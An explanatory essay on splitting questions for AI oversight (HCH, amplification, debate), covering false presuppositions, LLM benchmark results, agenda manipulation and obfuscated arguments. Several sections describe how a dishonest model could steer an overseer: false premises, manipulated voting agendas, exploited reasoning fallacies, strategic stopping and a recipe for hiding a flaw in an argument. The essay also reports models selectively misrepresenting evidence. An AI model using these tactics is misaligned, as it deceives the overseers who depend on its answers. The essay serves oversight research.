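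On Bas van Fraassen's account of "why" questions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Why did this server crash when the other nine didn't?" presupposes that this server crashed, that the others didn't, and that something relevant explains the difference. If the background knowledge doesn't include the first two, the question does not arise. If only the third is false, the question arises but has no answer. Van Fraassen's own example is a disease that strikes one of ten equally vulnerable patients purely by chance. A stray memory error could likewise crash one of ten identical servers, and an investigator who insisted on a reason would no doubt find some difference between them.

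### The price of "none of these"

The simplest way to repair a loaded question, as with the missing passport, is to add an answer that covers everything else. The overseer could ask, "Was it the date library, the database library or something else?" "Something else" is safer than "neither", which could leave the question without a true answer if each update works alone but the two clash when the team installs both.

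The repaired question always has a true answer, but it is less useful than the loaded one appeared to be. Either answer to the loaded question settled whether the fault was in the team's code. The answer "something else" does not, because the cause might be the pricing code, a server setting or the bank. By the earlier tests, the sub-question now preserves soundness, but it is no longer jointly sufficient and fails the narrowing condition. The repair is still an improvement, because the overseer lacked the same information before and can now see that she needs to ask another question.

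Sometimes the extra answer narrows the main question, but only slightly. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely changes caused a fault, and the overseer wants to know which. If she asks which of two changes was the cause and allows the answer "something else", there is an 80 per cent chance that she will get that answer and still have eight possible causes. If she asks whether the cause is among a particular five, she will have five possible causes left either way.

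A worker can answer "neither" to a sub-question only if the decomposition has a branch for that reply, even if ordinary speakers are free to give answers that a question doesn't offer. Floris Roelofsen, in a chapter of Cordes's volume, suggests that questions with words like "who" and "where" don't rule out negative answers, though many theorists suppose they do. On this view, someone who replies "Nowhere" to "Where is God?" is answering the question rather than rejecting it.

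### Do language models notice?

In an automated decomposition, a language model may have to notice that none of the suggested answers is true. Researchers have tested a related skill by asking models questions that contain false presuppositions. Early test sets, such as CREPE and (QA)² from 2023, used questions that people had posted on Reddit or typed into a search engine, and more recent test sets are harder.

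In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from 994 common myths about cancer. They had language models write patients' questions that took the myths for granted, and kept those that a model then answered without correcting the myth. Cancer doctors checked these questions and approved 585. In one, the writer's mother has advanced lymphoma, and her companions have said she will get no treatment because of the late stage. The writer asks what to expect. A good reply would explain that even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable, but a model described palliative care.

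GPT-5 did best, fully correcting the false presupposition in 42.1 per cent of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41.4 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0 per cent. The models would probably fail less often in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected questions that earlier models failed.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to make models more careful. They used an automatic method to optimise a cautionary prompt, and added a monitoring agent to a system in which several copies of GPT-4o discuss a case. They also tested 150 questions that models had wrongly flagged as containing false presuppositions. The paper's detailed results, which differ somewhat from the figures in its abstract, show a large cost:

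| System | False presuppositions corrected | Sound questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with cautionary prompt | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with cautionary prompt | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-4o group | 2% | 90% |
| GPT-4o group with monitor | 81% | 35% |

With the monitor, the group objected to about two-thirds of the questions that had nothing wrong with them.

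Letting a model reason before it replies helps a little. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) built questions from about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared at five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it with evidence. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 per cent at the highest strength. In some of those highest-strength cases, the model may have been obeying the user's demand for a supporting article.

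Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies, from two of the models, that supported a false claim. The model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning in 57 per cent of them, and in 43 per cent its reasoning showed it choosing to present evidence selectively or misrepresent facts. An overseer who read only the final reply could easily miss both.

The trade-off in *Cancer-Myth* also appears outside medicine. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared several methods on four test sets and found that methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also wrongly flagged more true ones. One common method is itself a decomposition. A model lists a question's presuppositions, checks each one and then writes a reply. To find out which step was failing, the researchers gave models the correct list and asked them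 only to check it.

With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 per cent of the false presuppositions from *Cancer-Myth* but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. The true ones came from the 150 questions that had already fooled other models, so they were unusually difficult. On simpler questions about facts in an online database, the model rejected 94 per cent of the false presuppositions and accepted 76 per cent of the true ones.

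Even the better result would give an overseer many false alarms. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and found a false presupposition in about 13. If 13 of every 100 presuppositions were false, a checker with the better error rates would object to about 33 of them, and about 12 of those objections would be correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that, at this frequency, simply answering the question scored higher overall than any of the special methods. However, their score treats a needless objection as at least as serious as a missed error, and an overseer of dangerous systems might reasonably consider a missed error worse. She also shouldn't rely on the 13 per cent figure if whoever writes the sub-questions might be trying to mislead her.

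Wang and colleagues trace the false alarms to checkers that reject whatever they cannot verify. Hintikka's rule would also stop an inquirer from relying on an unverified presupposition, but she would look for more evidence before declaring it false. Checkers like these might therefore help an overseer list the assumptions she still has to establish, provided she doesn't treat their objections as corrections. Newer models may make fewer errors of both kinds.

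### Which answer is better?

Presuppositions also make it hard to say what the judge of a debate should judge. Barnes and Christiano use the same example, the bald King of France. Some philosophers call "The King of France is bald" false, while others say it is neither true nor false. A judge who has to choose between true and false might well call it false, and a debater could then claim that the judge had agreed the king has hair.

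Barnes and Christiano have the judge decide which of two answers to a question is better. Each debater writes sub-questions and answers them, and the opponent may propose different answers. If one debater asks which library update caused the fault and answers "the database update", the other can reply, "Neither. The pricing code rounds totals wrongly." The judge can prefer this reply without deciding whether the first answer was false or had no truth value, and nobody needs to have included "none of these" as an option beforehand.

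This solves the judge's problem with truth values, but it relies on the opponent to notice a false presupposition. If both debaters wrongly assume that a library is at fault, the judge will compare the date library with the database library and choose the better of two wrong answers. An opponent who does notice the mistake must also persuade the judge. If he knows that neither library is responsible but not what is, she may prefer a specific answer because it seems more helpful. HCH and amplification have no opponent, so whoever receives the sub-question has to object to it.

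The timing of the opponent's objection can also matter, because under Barnes and Christiano's rule, answers to a debater's question are conditional on that debater's earlier answers. Suppose a debater has already asked "Is one of the library updates to blame?" and answered "yes". If she then asks which one, her opponent has to answer as if one of them were to blame, so he needs to object at the earlier question. If she never stated the assumption, he can answer "neither". The rule therefore protects an assumption only if the debater has stated it, which gives her opponent a chance to attack it.

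The main question may also be loaded. In their experiments with physics problems, Barnes and Christiano let debaters consult a "question-definer", who explained what the wording of a problem meant. The definer read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications were usual, and saw the debaters' queries about wording but not the debate itself. This works for a textbook problem, where somebody can stipulate that a string has no mass, but stipulation can't settle whether a fault is in a library.

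## How can a dishonest model steer which sub-questions are asked?

A model can mislead an overseer even if every sub-answer she receives is true. If it influences how her main question is split, it can supply the premises that connect the sub-answers to that question, choose among several valid ways of splitting it, set the order in which she considers the sub-questions, or decide when she stops asking. The rules for valid questions protect her against only some of the ways a model could misuse this influence.

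### True answers and a false premise

The search scenario about Andrew's journey relies on four premises, and no path through it ends in Rome. Suppose Andrew went to Rome on an Air France flight. Three of the premises are then true. The first is that he left for Paris, London or Rome. The second is that he left for London if and only if he flew by BA or Ryanair, which holds because he did neither. The third is about what follows if he didn't fly by Air France, and it holds because he did. The false premise is "If he flew by Air France, he left for Paris." The overseer asks the only query that arises, "Did he fly by Air France?" The airline truthfully answers "yes", and she wrongly concludes that he is in Paris.

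Every step in this search is valid, but the golden path theorem doesn't protect her, because it guarantees a true conclusion only if all the premises are true. Checking the sub-answer more carefully wouldn't help either. She would have to check the premises, which may be harder. One booking record shows which airline Andrew used, but a premise that links airlines to destinations covers many possible journeys.

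She might notice the deception from the shape of the tree. If no path leads to one of the possible answers to her main question, the premises have ruled out that answer before any sub-question is asked, and she can demand to know why. A careful liar could avoid this by choosing premises that give every answer a path. Suppose the model says that Andrew flew by one of the three airlines, and that Air France would have taken him to Paris, BA to London and Ryanair to Rome. Each city now has a path, but the true answer that he flew Air France still leads to Paris.

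Wiśniewski's rules for search scenarios even allow queries that make no difference to the conclusion. No premise may be a direct answer to the main question, but two premises may settle it together. For example, the premises can be "Andrew left for Paris or London" and "Andrew did not leave for London". The scenario can then ask whether Andrew had breakfast and conclude that he left for Paris whatever the answer. An overseer who saw a long list of such queries, all with true and well-documented answers, might think the model had done a lot of research.

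Strong erotetic implication would rule out the question about breakfast, because it requires each sub-answer to add something to the premises. It would also rule out the question about Air France in the original scenario, where a "no" adds nothing to premises that have already excluded Rome. But it would allow that question in the version where each city has a path. A stricter logic of questions can therefore stop a model from padding an inquiry with useless questions, but it can't stop the model from lying in the premises.

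### Choosing what people vote on

A dishonest model can also do harm when all the premises are true. Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether a company may release a program that an AI has written. They agree that it may do so if and only if the program is both secure and accurate, but they disagree about the program:

| | Is it secure? | Is it accurate? | May the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
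| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a majority of reviewers thinks a program is secure and a majority thinks it is accurate, yet a majority opposes its release. An AI that wants the program released can propose separate votes on security and accuracy, followed by the agreed rule that a secure and accurate program is released, while an AI that wants to prevent the release can propose a direct vote. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, describes the same problem in a court with three judges, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox. Each reviewer's opinions are consistent, and the split into sub-questions has no logical fault, since the two sub-questions are jointly sufficient and preserve soundness.

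In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) gives an example of someone choosing questions to get the answer he wants. The chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but he knows that most members don't expect them to. He replaces the question "Will prices rise?" with "Will the economy grow?" and "If the economy grows, will prices rise?" On a board of three, the first member answers "yes" to all three questions. The second expects neither growth nor rising prices, but agrees that growth would make prices rise. The third expects growth without rising prices. Each of the two new questions gets two "yes" votes, and the majority answers together entail that prices will rise.

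Whether growth would raise prices is a question about an implication statement, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the chair's two propositions. Both dissenting board members do, but they reject different propositions, so a majority still accepts each one. A single judge can therefore use implication statements to detect a bad argument more reliably than a committee can.

Other procedures besides majority voting have this weakness. Dietrich calls a way of combining judgments fully agenda-insensitive if nobody can reverse a group's judgment by changing which propositions it votes on. This includes judgments that merely follow from the votes, such as the board's conclusion about prices. He shows that, for any agenda with more than one issue, the only fully agenda-insensitive procedures are those that always adopt a particular member's opinions and those that give the same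 result whatever the members think.

He also considers a weaker requirement that protects only the propositions the group votes on and any judgment that all its members share. If the group must also adopt any complete set of opinions that its members hold unanimously, it must still follow one member. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and agendas whose propositions form a chain, such as "Prices will rise by at most 1 per cent", "by at most 2 per cent" and so on. These results assume that the group must reach a consistent verdict on every issue, whatever consistent opinions its members hold.

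The order of the votes can also change the outcome, even when the reviewers' opinions stay the same. List describes groups that vote on propositions one at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding. When earlier decisions settle a new proposition, the group accepts what follows from them, and otherwise it follows its own view. If the reviewers start with security and accuracy, they accept both and have to approve the release. If they first reject the release and then agree that the program is secure, they have to declare it inaccurate, although two of the three think it is accurate. If they first reject the release and then agree that the program is accurate, they have to declare it insecure.

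List proves that changing the order can produce contradictory outcomes only if the views that go into the process violate a consistency condition. A person can avoid this by having consistent views, but a group may be unable to, because its majority views can conflict even when each member's views are consistent. He also shows that the problem gives members a reason to lie. Reviewer 3, who opposes the release, could block it by falsely denying that the program is accurate. A dishonest model on a panel of AI judges could do the same.

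These results matter for oversight when a decomposition pools answers from separate sources. Panels of judges do this, but factored cognition can have the same problem without any voting. If Reviewer 2 receives only the question about security and Reviewer 3 only the question about accuracy, both say "yes", and the rule approves a release that both oppose. Whoever assigns sub-questions to workers could arrange this deliberately. HCH is less exposed because its workers are copies of one person, although copies who see different parts of a problem might still form conflicting views. The problem doesn't arise with a single judge whose opinions are consistent and settled. If she thinks the program is both secure and accurate, she would also approve its release in a direct vote.

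### What comes first

A single judge often hasn't settled her opinions before she hears the questions. In 2013 Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas proposed the erotetic theory of reasoning, which traces many common errors to the way people handle questions. Hoek (2023) introduces the theory in *Review of Philipp Koralus’ Reason and Inquiry* with a puzzle that has two premises. The first is that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. The second is that Jane is kneeling by the fire. In an experiment by Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird, 90 per cent of participants concluded that Jane was watching TV. This doesn't follow, because Mark may be standing at the window and peering into the garden while Jane kneels by the fire with the TV off.

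According to the theory, people treat "either … or" as a question with two possible answers, and the next piece of information as a reply to it. "Jane is kneeling by the fire" matches part of the answer about Jane and no part of the answer about Mark, so they drop the answer about Mark, which leaves only the one that mentions the TV. This habit saves people the effort of keeping several possibilities in mind, and it often does no harm.

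A dishonest model could exploit it without saying anything false. In the online shop example, payments fail because the new pricing code rounds some totals wrongly. The model tells the overseer, "Either the database update is large and caused the fault, or the pricing code rounds some totals wrongly." This statement is true because its second half is true. The model then suggests the sub-question "Is the database update large?" The overseer checks and finds that it is. If she reasons like most people in the experiment, she will blame the database.

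She could avoid ruling out the pricing code too early by first asking whether the database update is large if the pricing code is at fault. This question splits the alternative about the pricing code into two cases, one with a large update and one with a small update. If she then learns that the update is large, she excludes only the case with the small update, and the pricing code remains a possible cause.

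Koralus and Sean Moss apply the same explanation to choices. Suppose a magazine sells an online subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. People are much more likely to choose the combination if the magazine also offers print alone for $125. On this account, "The combination is better than print alone" seems to answer the question "Which subscription is best?", so people stop considering the online subscription. A model that favoured the more expensive of two transport designs could try the same trick by adding a third design that costs as much but carries fewer passengers, then asking the planner to compare the two expensive designs.

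Hoek thinks Koralus has identified a real pattern behind these errors, but notes that each example needs its own assumptions to fit that pattern. He also criticises the theory for becoming far more complicated as it covers more kinds of reasoning. But an overseer can take precautions against the particular errors it describes without needing the whole theory.

Language models make similar mistakes. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They presented the problems as short stories, such as an alchemist's notes on imaginary substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. On average, the models gave a logically correct answer 40.6 per cent of the time; individual models ranged from 18.6 to 91.7 per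 cent.

Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' replies, were no more accurate on these problems. But when they were wrong, they were more likely to make the error that the theory predicts for people, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.36.

Richardson and colleagues then reversed the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference. This turned 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, 50 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that someone who first hears that Jane is kneeling by the fire has no open question for this fact to answer, and so may keep both alternatives on hearing them.

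The researchers chose problems whose original order should mislead a reasoner, so the result doesn't show that hearing the facts first is always safer. The models are also old by now, and those designed to reason at length could use only 2,400 tokens (word fragments) to do so. Current models may make far fewer of these errors. An overseer who uses an AI judge can still easily check for them by giving the judge the same material in reverse order. If the verdict changes, the order influenced at least one of the two verdicts.

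### When to stop

A search scenario ends only when it reaches an answer to the main question, so a model that followed the rules could not stop early. With messier questions, people weigh one consideration after another until they feel sure or run out of time. Suppose 21 considerations bear on the choice between two transport designs, and each is equally likely to favour either design. If the planner goes through all 21 and picks the design that most of them favour, each design has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen.

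If a model that favours the second design can end the inquiry at any time, it will stop as soon as the considerations for that design outnumber those against. Even if it has none of the answers in advance, the design will be ahead at some point about 83 per cent of the time. If it has all the answers, it can put a favourable consideration first and stop there.

The planner can remove this advantage by fixing the list of questions and its length before anyone sees an answer. But then she can't use earlier answers to choose later questions. As a compromise, she could let the model suggest further questions but not decide when there are enough.

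The opposite tactic is to prevent an inquiry from ending. Barnes and Christiano describe how this could happen in a debate where control goes to one side or the other at random. A dishonest debater can ask the same question every time it has control, so the debate never reaches a statement simple enough for the judge to assess.

### Who chooses in HCH and in debate

HCH and debate give these levers to different people:

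| Lever | HCH | Debate under Barnes and Christiano's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The person answering, who relies on her own beliefs and the sub-answers | Each debater, subject to the opponent's objections |
| Choice of split | The person answering | Each debater, for its own argument |
| Order | The person answering | Whichever debater wins the right to choose the next topic |
| Stopping | The person answering, within her time limit | Both debaters, by declining to pay for another round |

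In HCH, everyone who can steer the sub-questions means well, so the main danger is that a person won't think of the right question, or will accept a false premise because she believes it. In debate, a dishonest model can use every method of steering them from the beginning, but it always has an opponent who wants to expose it.

In amplification, if the model X takes over from the human expert H in choosing the sub-questions, X gains all the control that H gives up, and there is no opponent to object to its choices. An overseer who isn't sure that X is honest therefore has good reason to let H keep choosing the sub-questions, or to add an opponent before handing the choice to X.

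### Letting an opponent choose

Barnes and Christiano introduced a formal structure for debates because dishonest debaters could evade questions and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. In each round, either side may object to the other's claims. The next round covers one claim and the objection to it, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater who claimed that anyone flying Air France had left for Paris could no longer change the subject to booking records. The opponent could object to the claim, propose it as the next topic and point to Air France's flights to Rome.

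The two debaters may want to continue with different claims, and choosing between their proposals at random would allow the endless repetition described above. Barnes and Christiano's solution is a rule they call recursion payments, under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose. The debate ends when neither is willing, so a dishonest debater cannot end it alone while the opponent is still willing to give up score to examine a weak claim.

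The penalty for each choice must be large enough to discourage a debater from repeating a question, but small enough that an honest debater can still gain by pursuing a flaw. Suppose that winning a debate earns one point. If the penalty is 0.05 points, a debater who keeps asking the same question will lose as much as a win is worth after 20 choices. If the penalty is 0.3 points, an honest debater who has to follow a flaw through four levels of argument will lose 1.2 points to win one.

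A dishonest debater can also steer with ambiguous statements. Suppose Andrew changed planes in Paris on his way to Rome. "He left for Paris" could mean that his first flight went there or that Paris was his final destination. The premise about Air France is true on the first meaning, but the conclusion answers the overseer's question only on the second. The debater could switch between the meanings depending on whether the judge was examining the premise or the conclusion.

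Cross-examining a saved copy of the debater makes this harder, because the copy has no information about which part of the argument the judge will examine. If its answer is that "left for Paris" refers to the first flight, the opponent can show that the conclusion doesn't answer the main question. If its answer is that Paris was the destination, the opponent can attack the premise. If its answers are inconsistent, the opponent can quote them to the judge.

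In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, the method catches debaters who change their story, but not those who tell the same false story every time. It also does little to help an opponent when the debater doesn't know where the flaw in its own argument is, as in an obfuscated argument.

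### What a judge can learn from the choice

A judge could also treat a debater's choice of topic as evidence. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing with Michael about whether a band was good. Michael praises the musician on the far left. The students could reply that the second musician from the left was terrible, or that the fourth was. About 66 per cent thought the reply about the second musician would be more persuasive. A debater who skips the nearest musicians seems to admit that they played well.

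Glazer and Rubinstein use a simple model to ask whether this is a mistake. A decision depends on five aspects, each equally likely to favour either side, and the listener wants to choose the side that most of them favour. Both debaters know all the facts and cannot lie. Debater 1 names one aspect that favours its side, and Debater 2 replies with one that favours its own. If a debater could name three, the listener could ask for three and always decide correctly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the limit on how much she can hear.

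There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If only Debater 1 spoke, even the best rule for the listener would give the wrong result in 10 of them. With a reply from Debater 2, the best rule is wrong in only three. Under one such rule, Debater 2 wins only if its reply defeats the aspect that Debater 1 named:

| Debater 2's reply | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 5 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspects 1 and 4 |
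| Aspect 3 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspects 3 and 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspects 2 and 4 |

Under this rule, if Debater 1 names aspect 1 and Debater 2 replies with aspect 3, Debater 1 wins. Debater 1 also wins if the two aspects are swapped, so the winner depends on who speaks first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has an inconsistency of this general kind. Judges who respond to the order of arguments are therefore not always making the error that Koralus describes. When they can hear only part of the evidence, they may do better by paying attention to order.

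This is useful for an overseer, but she shouldn't apply it too confidently. The three remaining mistakes are unavoidable, even with debaters who know everything and never lie. The best rule is also hard to explain, and a rule that arranges the aspects in a line and distinguishes only neighbours from non-neighbours makes five mistakes at best. With real debaters, a weak reply might mean only that the opponent didn't think of a better one.

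### Making the choice hard to exploit

Another defence is to train a model so that it cannot consistently favour the valid options that suit it. *Unexploitable search* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes this for tasks with many good solutions. For example, a dishonest model advising scientists could give sound suggestions every time, yet systematically leave out whatever the scientists had overlooked. Choosing sub-questions also has many good solutions, because a question can usually be broken down in many reasonable ways.

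The proposal is a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Bob chooses a test that flags some solutions as evil. Alice then produces a solution without seeing the test. If the test doesn't flag her solution, she wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce another solution that scores about as well and that the test doesn't flag.

Suppose Alice lists sub-questions for the transport planner and always leaves out construction time. Bob can choose a test that flags such lists, then write an equally good list that includes construction time. To avoid losing regularly, Alice has to vary her lists. If both players had unlimited computing power, she would do best by choosing uniformly at random among all the high-scoring solutions. The proposal also assumes that every bad solution has a good one near it that scores about as well. Under these assumptions, at least half of Alice's solutions would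 be good.

A 50 per cent guarantee is weak if the planner asks for only one list. If she asked for ten, and Alice drew each one independently with at least a 50 per cent chance of including construction time, the chance that all ten left it out would be at most about one in 1,000. But the guarantee applies only to ideal players. The proposal leaves open whether the game works when players have limited computing power, and it reports no experiment.

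A more basic objection, from one commenter on the proposal, is that Bob can choose a test that flags good solutions. If Alice always included construction time, he could flag every list that mentions it and write an equally high-scoring list that doesn't. An honest Alice would then have an incentive to leave it out some of the time. Someone replied that Alice would still find it hard to serve one hidden goal across many tasks, which may be enough when no single failure is a disaster. They conceded that high-stakes cases would need a much stronger assumption, which probably doesn't hold for hidden flaws in code.

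The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a careful person would do in its place. For sub-questions, the model would be penalised for straying far from the questions such a person would ask. This would make it harder for the model to systematically leave questions out, but would also give it less freedom to ask a good question that no person had thought of.

### Judgments that survive further questions

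An overseer could test whether her conclusion depends on which questions the model chooses, instead of controlling how it chooses them. A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if it would stay the same no matter which further questions, from an appropriate range, she considered. Koralus proved that conclusions reached in this state are valid in classical logic. Hoek found an error in the first version of the theorem, but a small correction fixes it.

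The overseer who blamed the database wasn't in erotetic equilibrium, because one question about the pricing code would have changed her mind. Erotetic equilibrium is therefore a natural standard for detecting when questions were badly ordered or ended too early. It gives less protection against a false premise. If she never doubts that Air France passengers go to Paris, valid reasoning from that premise won't lead her to the answer "Rome", though asking whether the premise is true might.

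Much depends on which questions count as appropriate, because someone who had to consider every possible question could never decide anything. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus argues that people need only respond to questions that arise, and that communities of inquirers gradually learn which ones matter in their field. Scientists, for instance, don't have to rule out that an evil demon is deceiving them before they trust an experiment. He accepts that nobody can completely settle which questions are appropriate, because that inquiry would itself need limits.

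Koralus also accepts that someone can manipulate people just by asking questions. In his example, a person in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables, a choice he would still endorse on reflection. The delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and a fear of missing out changes his mind. Koralus concludes that questions preserve a person's ownership of her judgments only if the questioner is trying to help her reach equilibrium. That is a reasonable requirement for a tutor, but an overseer who suspects a model of dishonesty cannot assume the model meets it.

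HAI Lab released a first prototype of its chatbot, Inquiry Chat, in 2026. A coding agent builds a graph of questions from a source text, and the chatbot tracks how close its user is to equilibrium as she works through the graph. The release includes two graphs based on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and tools for making others. Publishing a graph helps oversight because other people can inspect it and add missing questions before anyone uses it. But the chatbot measures equilibrium only against the questions in the graph, so a dishonest model that built the graph could still leave out a question that would have changed the user's mind.

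## What if nobody can find the false step?

Debate relies on an opponent who can point to the weak step in a bad argument. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate on people, they found rules that dealt with evasion, ambiguity and endless repetition, but none that dealt with obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that some step is false but neither knows which. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that even they found very hard to locate.

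### Debates about physics problems

The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who could not have solved them. Barnes and Christiano first hired judges through an online platform, but the judgments were poor, partly because the judges seemed inattentive. They then accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate problems would be hard for the judges.

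The problems were about physics, such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater would defend a wrong answer with a tree of sub-answers, in which the answers at each level were supposed to imply the one above. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except to look at every statement. At the early branches, it wasn't even clear which half of the tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

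A judge has trouble telling a debate about an obfuscated argument from one about a long, honest argument. In both cases, one debater says the argument probably has no flaw, and the other says it probably has one but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step she checks in an obfuscated one.

She might look for other signs of obfuscation. Obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, and one error ruins them, but honest arguments can be like that too. Obfuscated arguments also don't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but an honest expert may have reached hers by intuition and then had to construct an argument that a layperson could follow. One reader of the post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons might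 be hard to defend. For example, after working on many physics problems, she may just feel that one approach will get messy and another won't.

The evidence comes from a small team's debates, and nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. These arguments were already known to be possible in theory, but the debates do show that people can produce them in ordinary language.

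### Is RSA-2048 prime?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding any of those factors. An honest debater can therefore say that RSA-2048 is composite, give the result of such a test, and prove that the test is reliable.

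The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. In a slightly tidied version of the example, he picks some X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and X.
2. It has no factor between X and its own square root.

A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so if both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but doesn't know which. If she could always tell, she could keep halving the range and factor the number in about 1,000 steps. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always say which half of the count was wrong, but only because the theorem allowed him unlimited computing power.

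Factoring has advanced quickly in 2026, so the example needs rechecking. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit (862-bit) RSA-260 in September. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu announced the result by posting a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260. The divisor had been very hard to find, but anyone with a computer could check it at once. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

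RSA-2048 is still far from being factored. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimated that factoring it would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896 with the best known method for ordinary computers. The site attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not to a mathematical breakthrough. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found the cheaper attacks in November, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. If someone factored RSA-2048, a longer number could replace it, as long as factoring remained hard in general.

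Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so an opponent's failure to find a factor means little, but a mistake in her own short proof would be easy to find. They worry more about cases where the two arguments look alike, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### How to hide a mistake from yourself

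Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building obfuscated arguments. The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these statements in the same way.

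The 50 per cent matters because it keeps the debater from knowing whether the sub-claims he picks are false. If he picked a sub-claim he knew to be false, an equally knowledgeable opponent would know it too and attack it.

In formal logic one can see exactly what happens. Suppose F is false, and A has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The debater claims A, and also A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). On the logician's reading of "if", exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. He then picks two more statements, B and C, each with a 50 per cent chance of being true. He uses B to defend A, and C to defend A ⇒ F. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false:

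| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If the 50 per cent chances are independent, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

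It is less clear how well the recipe works outside logic, because a debater may struggle to find suitable sub-claims. In 2025 Barnes wrote that the recipe might well fail for arbitrary claims if the debaters' knowledge has a certain amount of structure.

### A valid split that doesn't help

The tests for a good decomposition do not detect this problem. For example, the main question "Does RSA-2048 have a factor up to its square root?" can be split into "Does it have one up to X?" and "Does it have one above X?" Every combination of answers settles the main question, and each sub-question has a true answer. The main question is reducible to the two sub-questions in Wiśniewski's sense. The sub-questions do fail the test of step-by-step usefulness, because a single "no" leaves the main question open, but any honest argument whose steps must all be right fails it in the same way.

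One could even construct a complete search scenario for finding the factor. The golden path theorem then guarantees a path on which every answer is true. The split is valid, but nobody can follow that path without knowing the answer to each query, and nobody knows the answers because they are too hard to compute.

Logics of questions have trouble representing this because they usually treat everything that follows from a person's information as already available. Arithmetic is the same in every possible state of the world, so in partition semantics "Is RSA-2048 prime?" has only one cell and any information settles it. "Is the moon full?" therefore entails the question about RSA-2048. Similarly, in inferential erotetic logic, if premises entail that RSA-2048 is composite, they don't evoke the question of whether it is prime.

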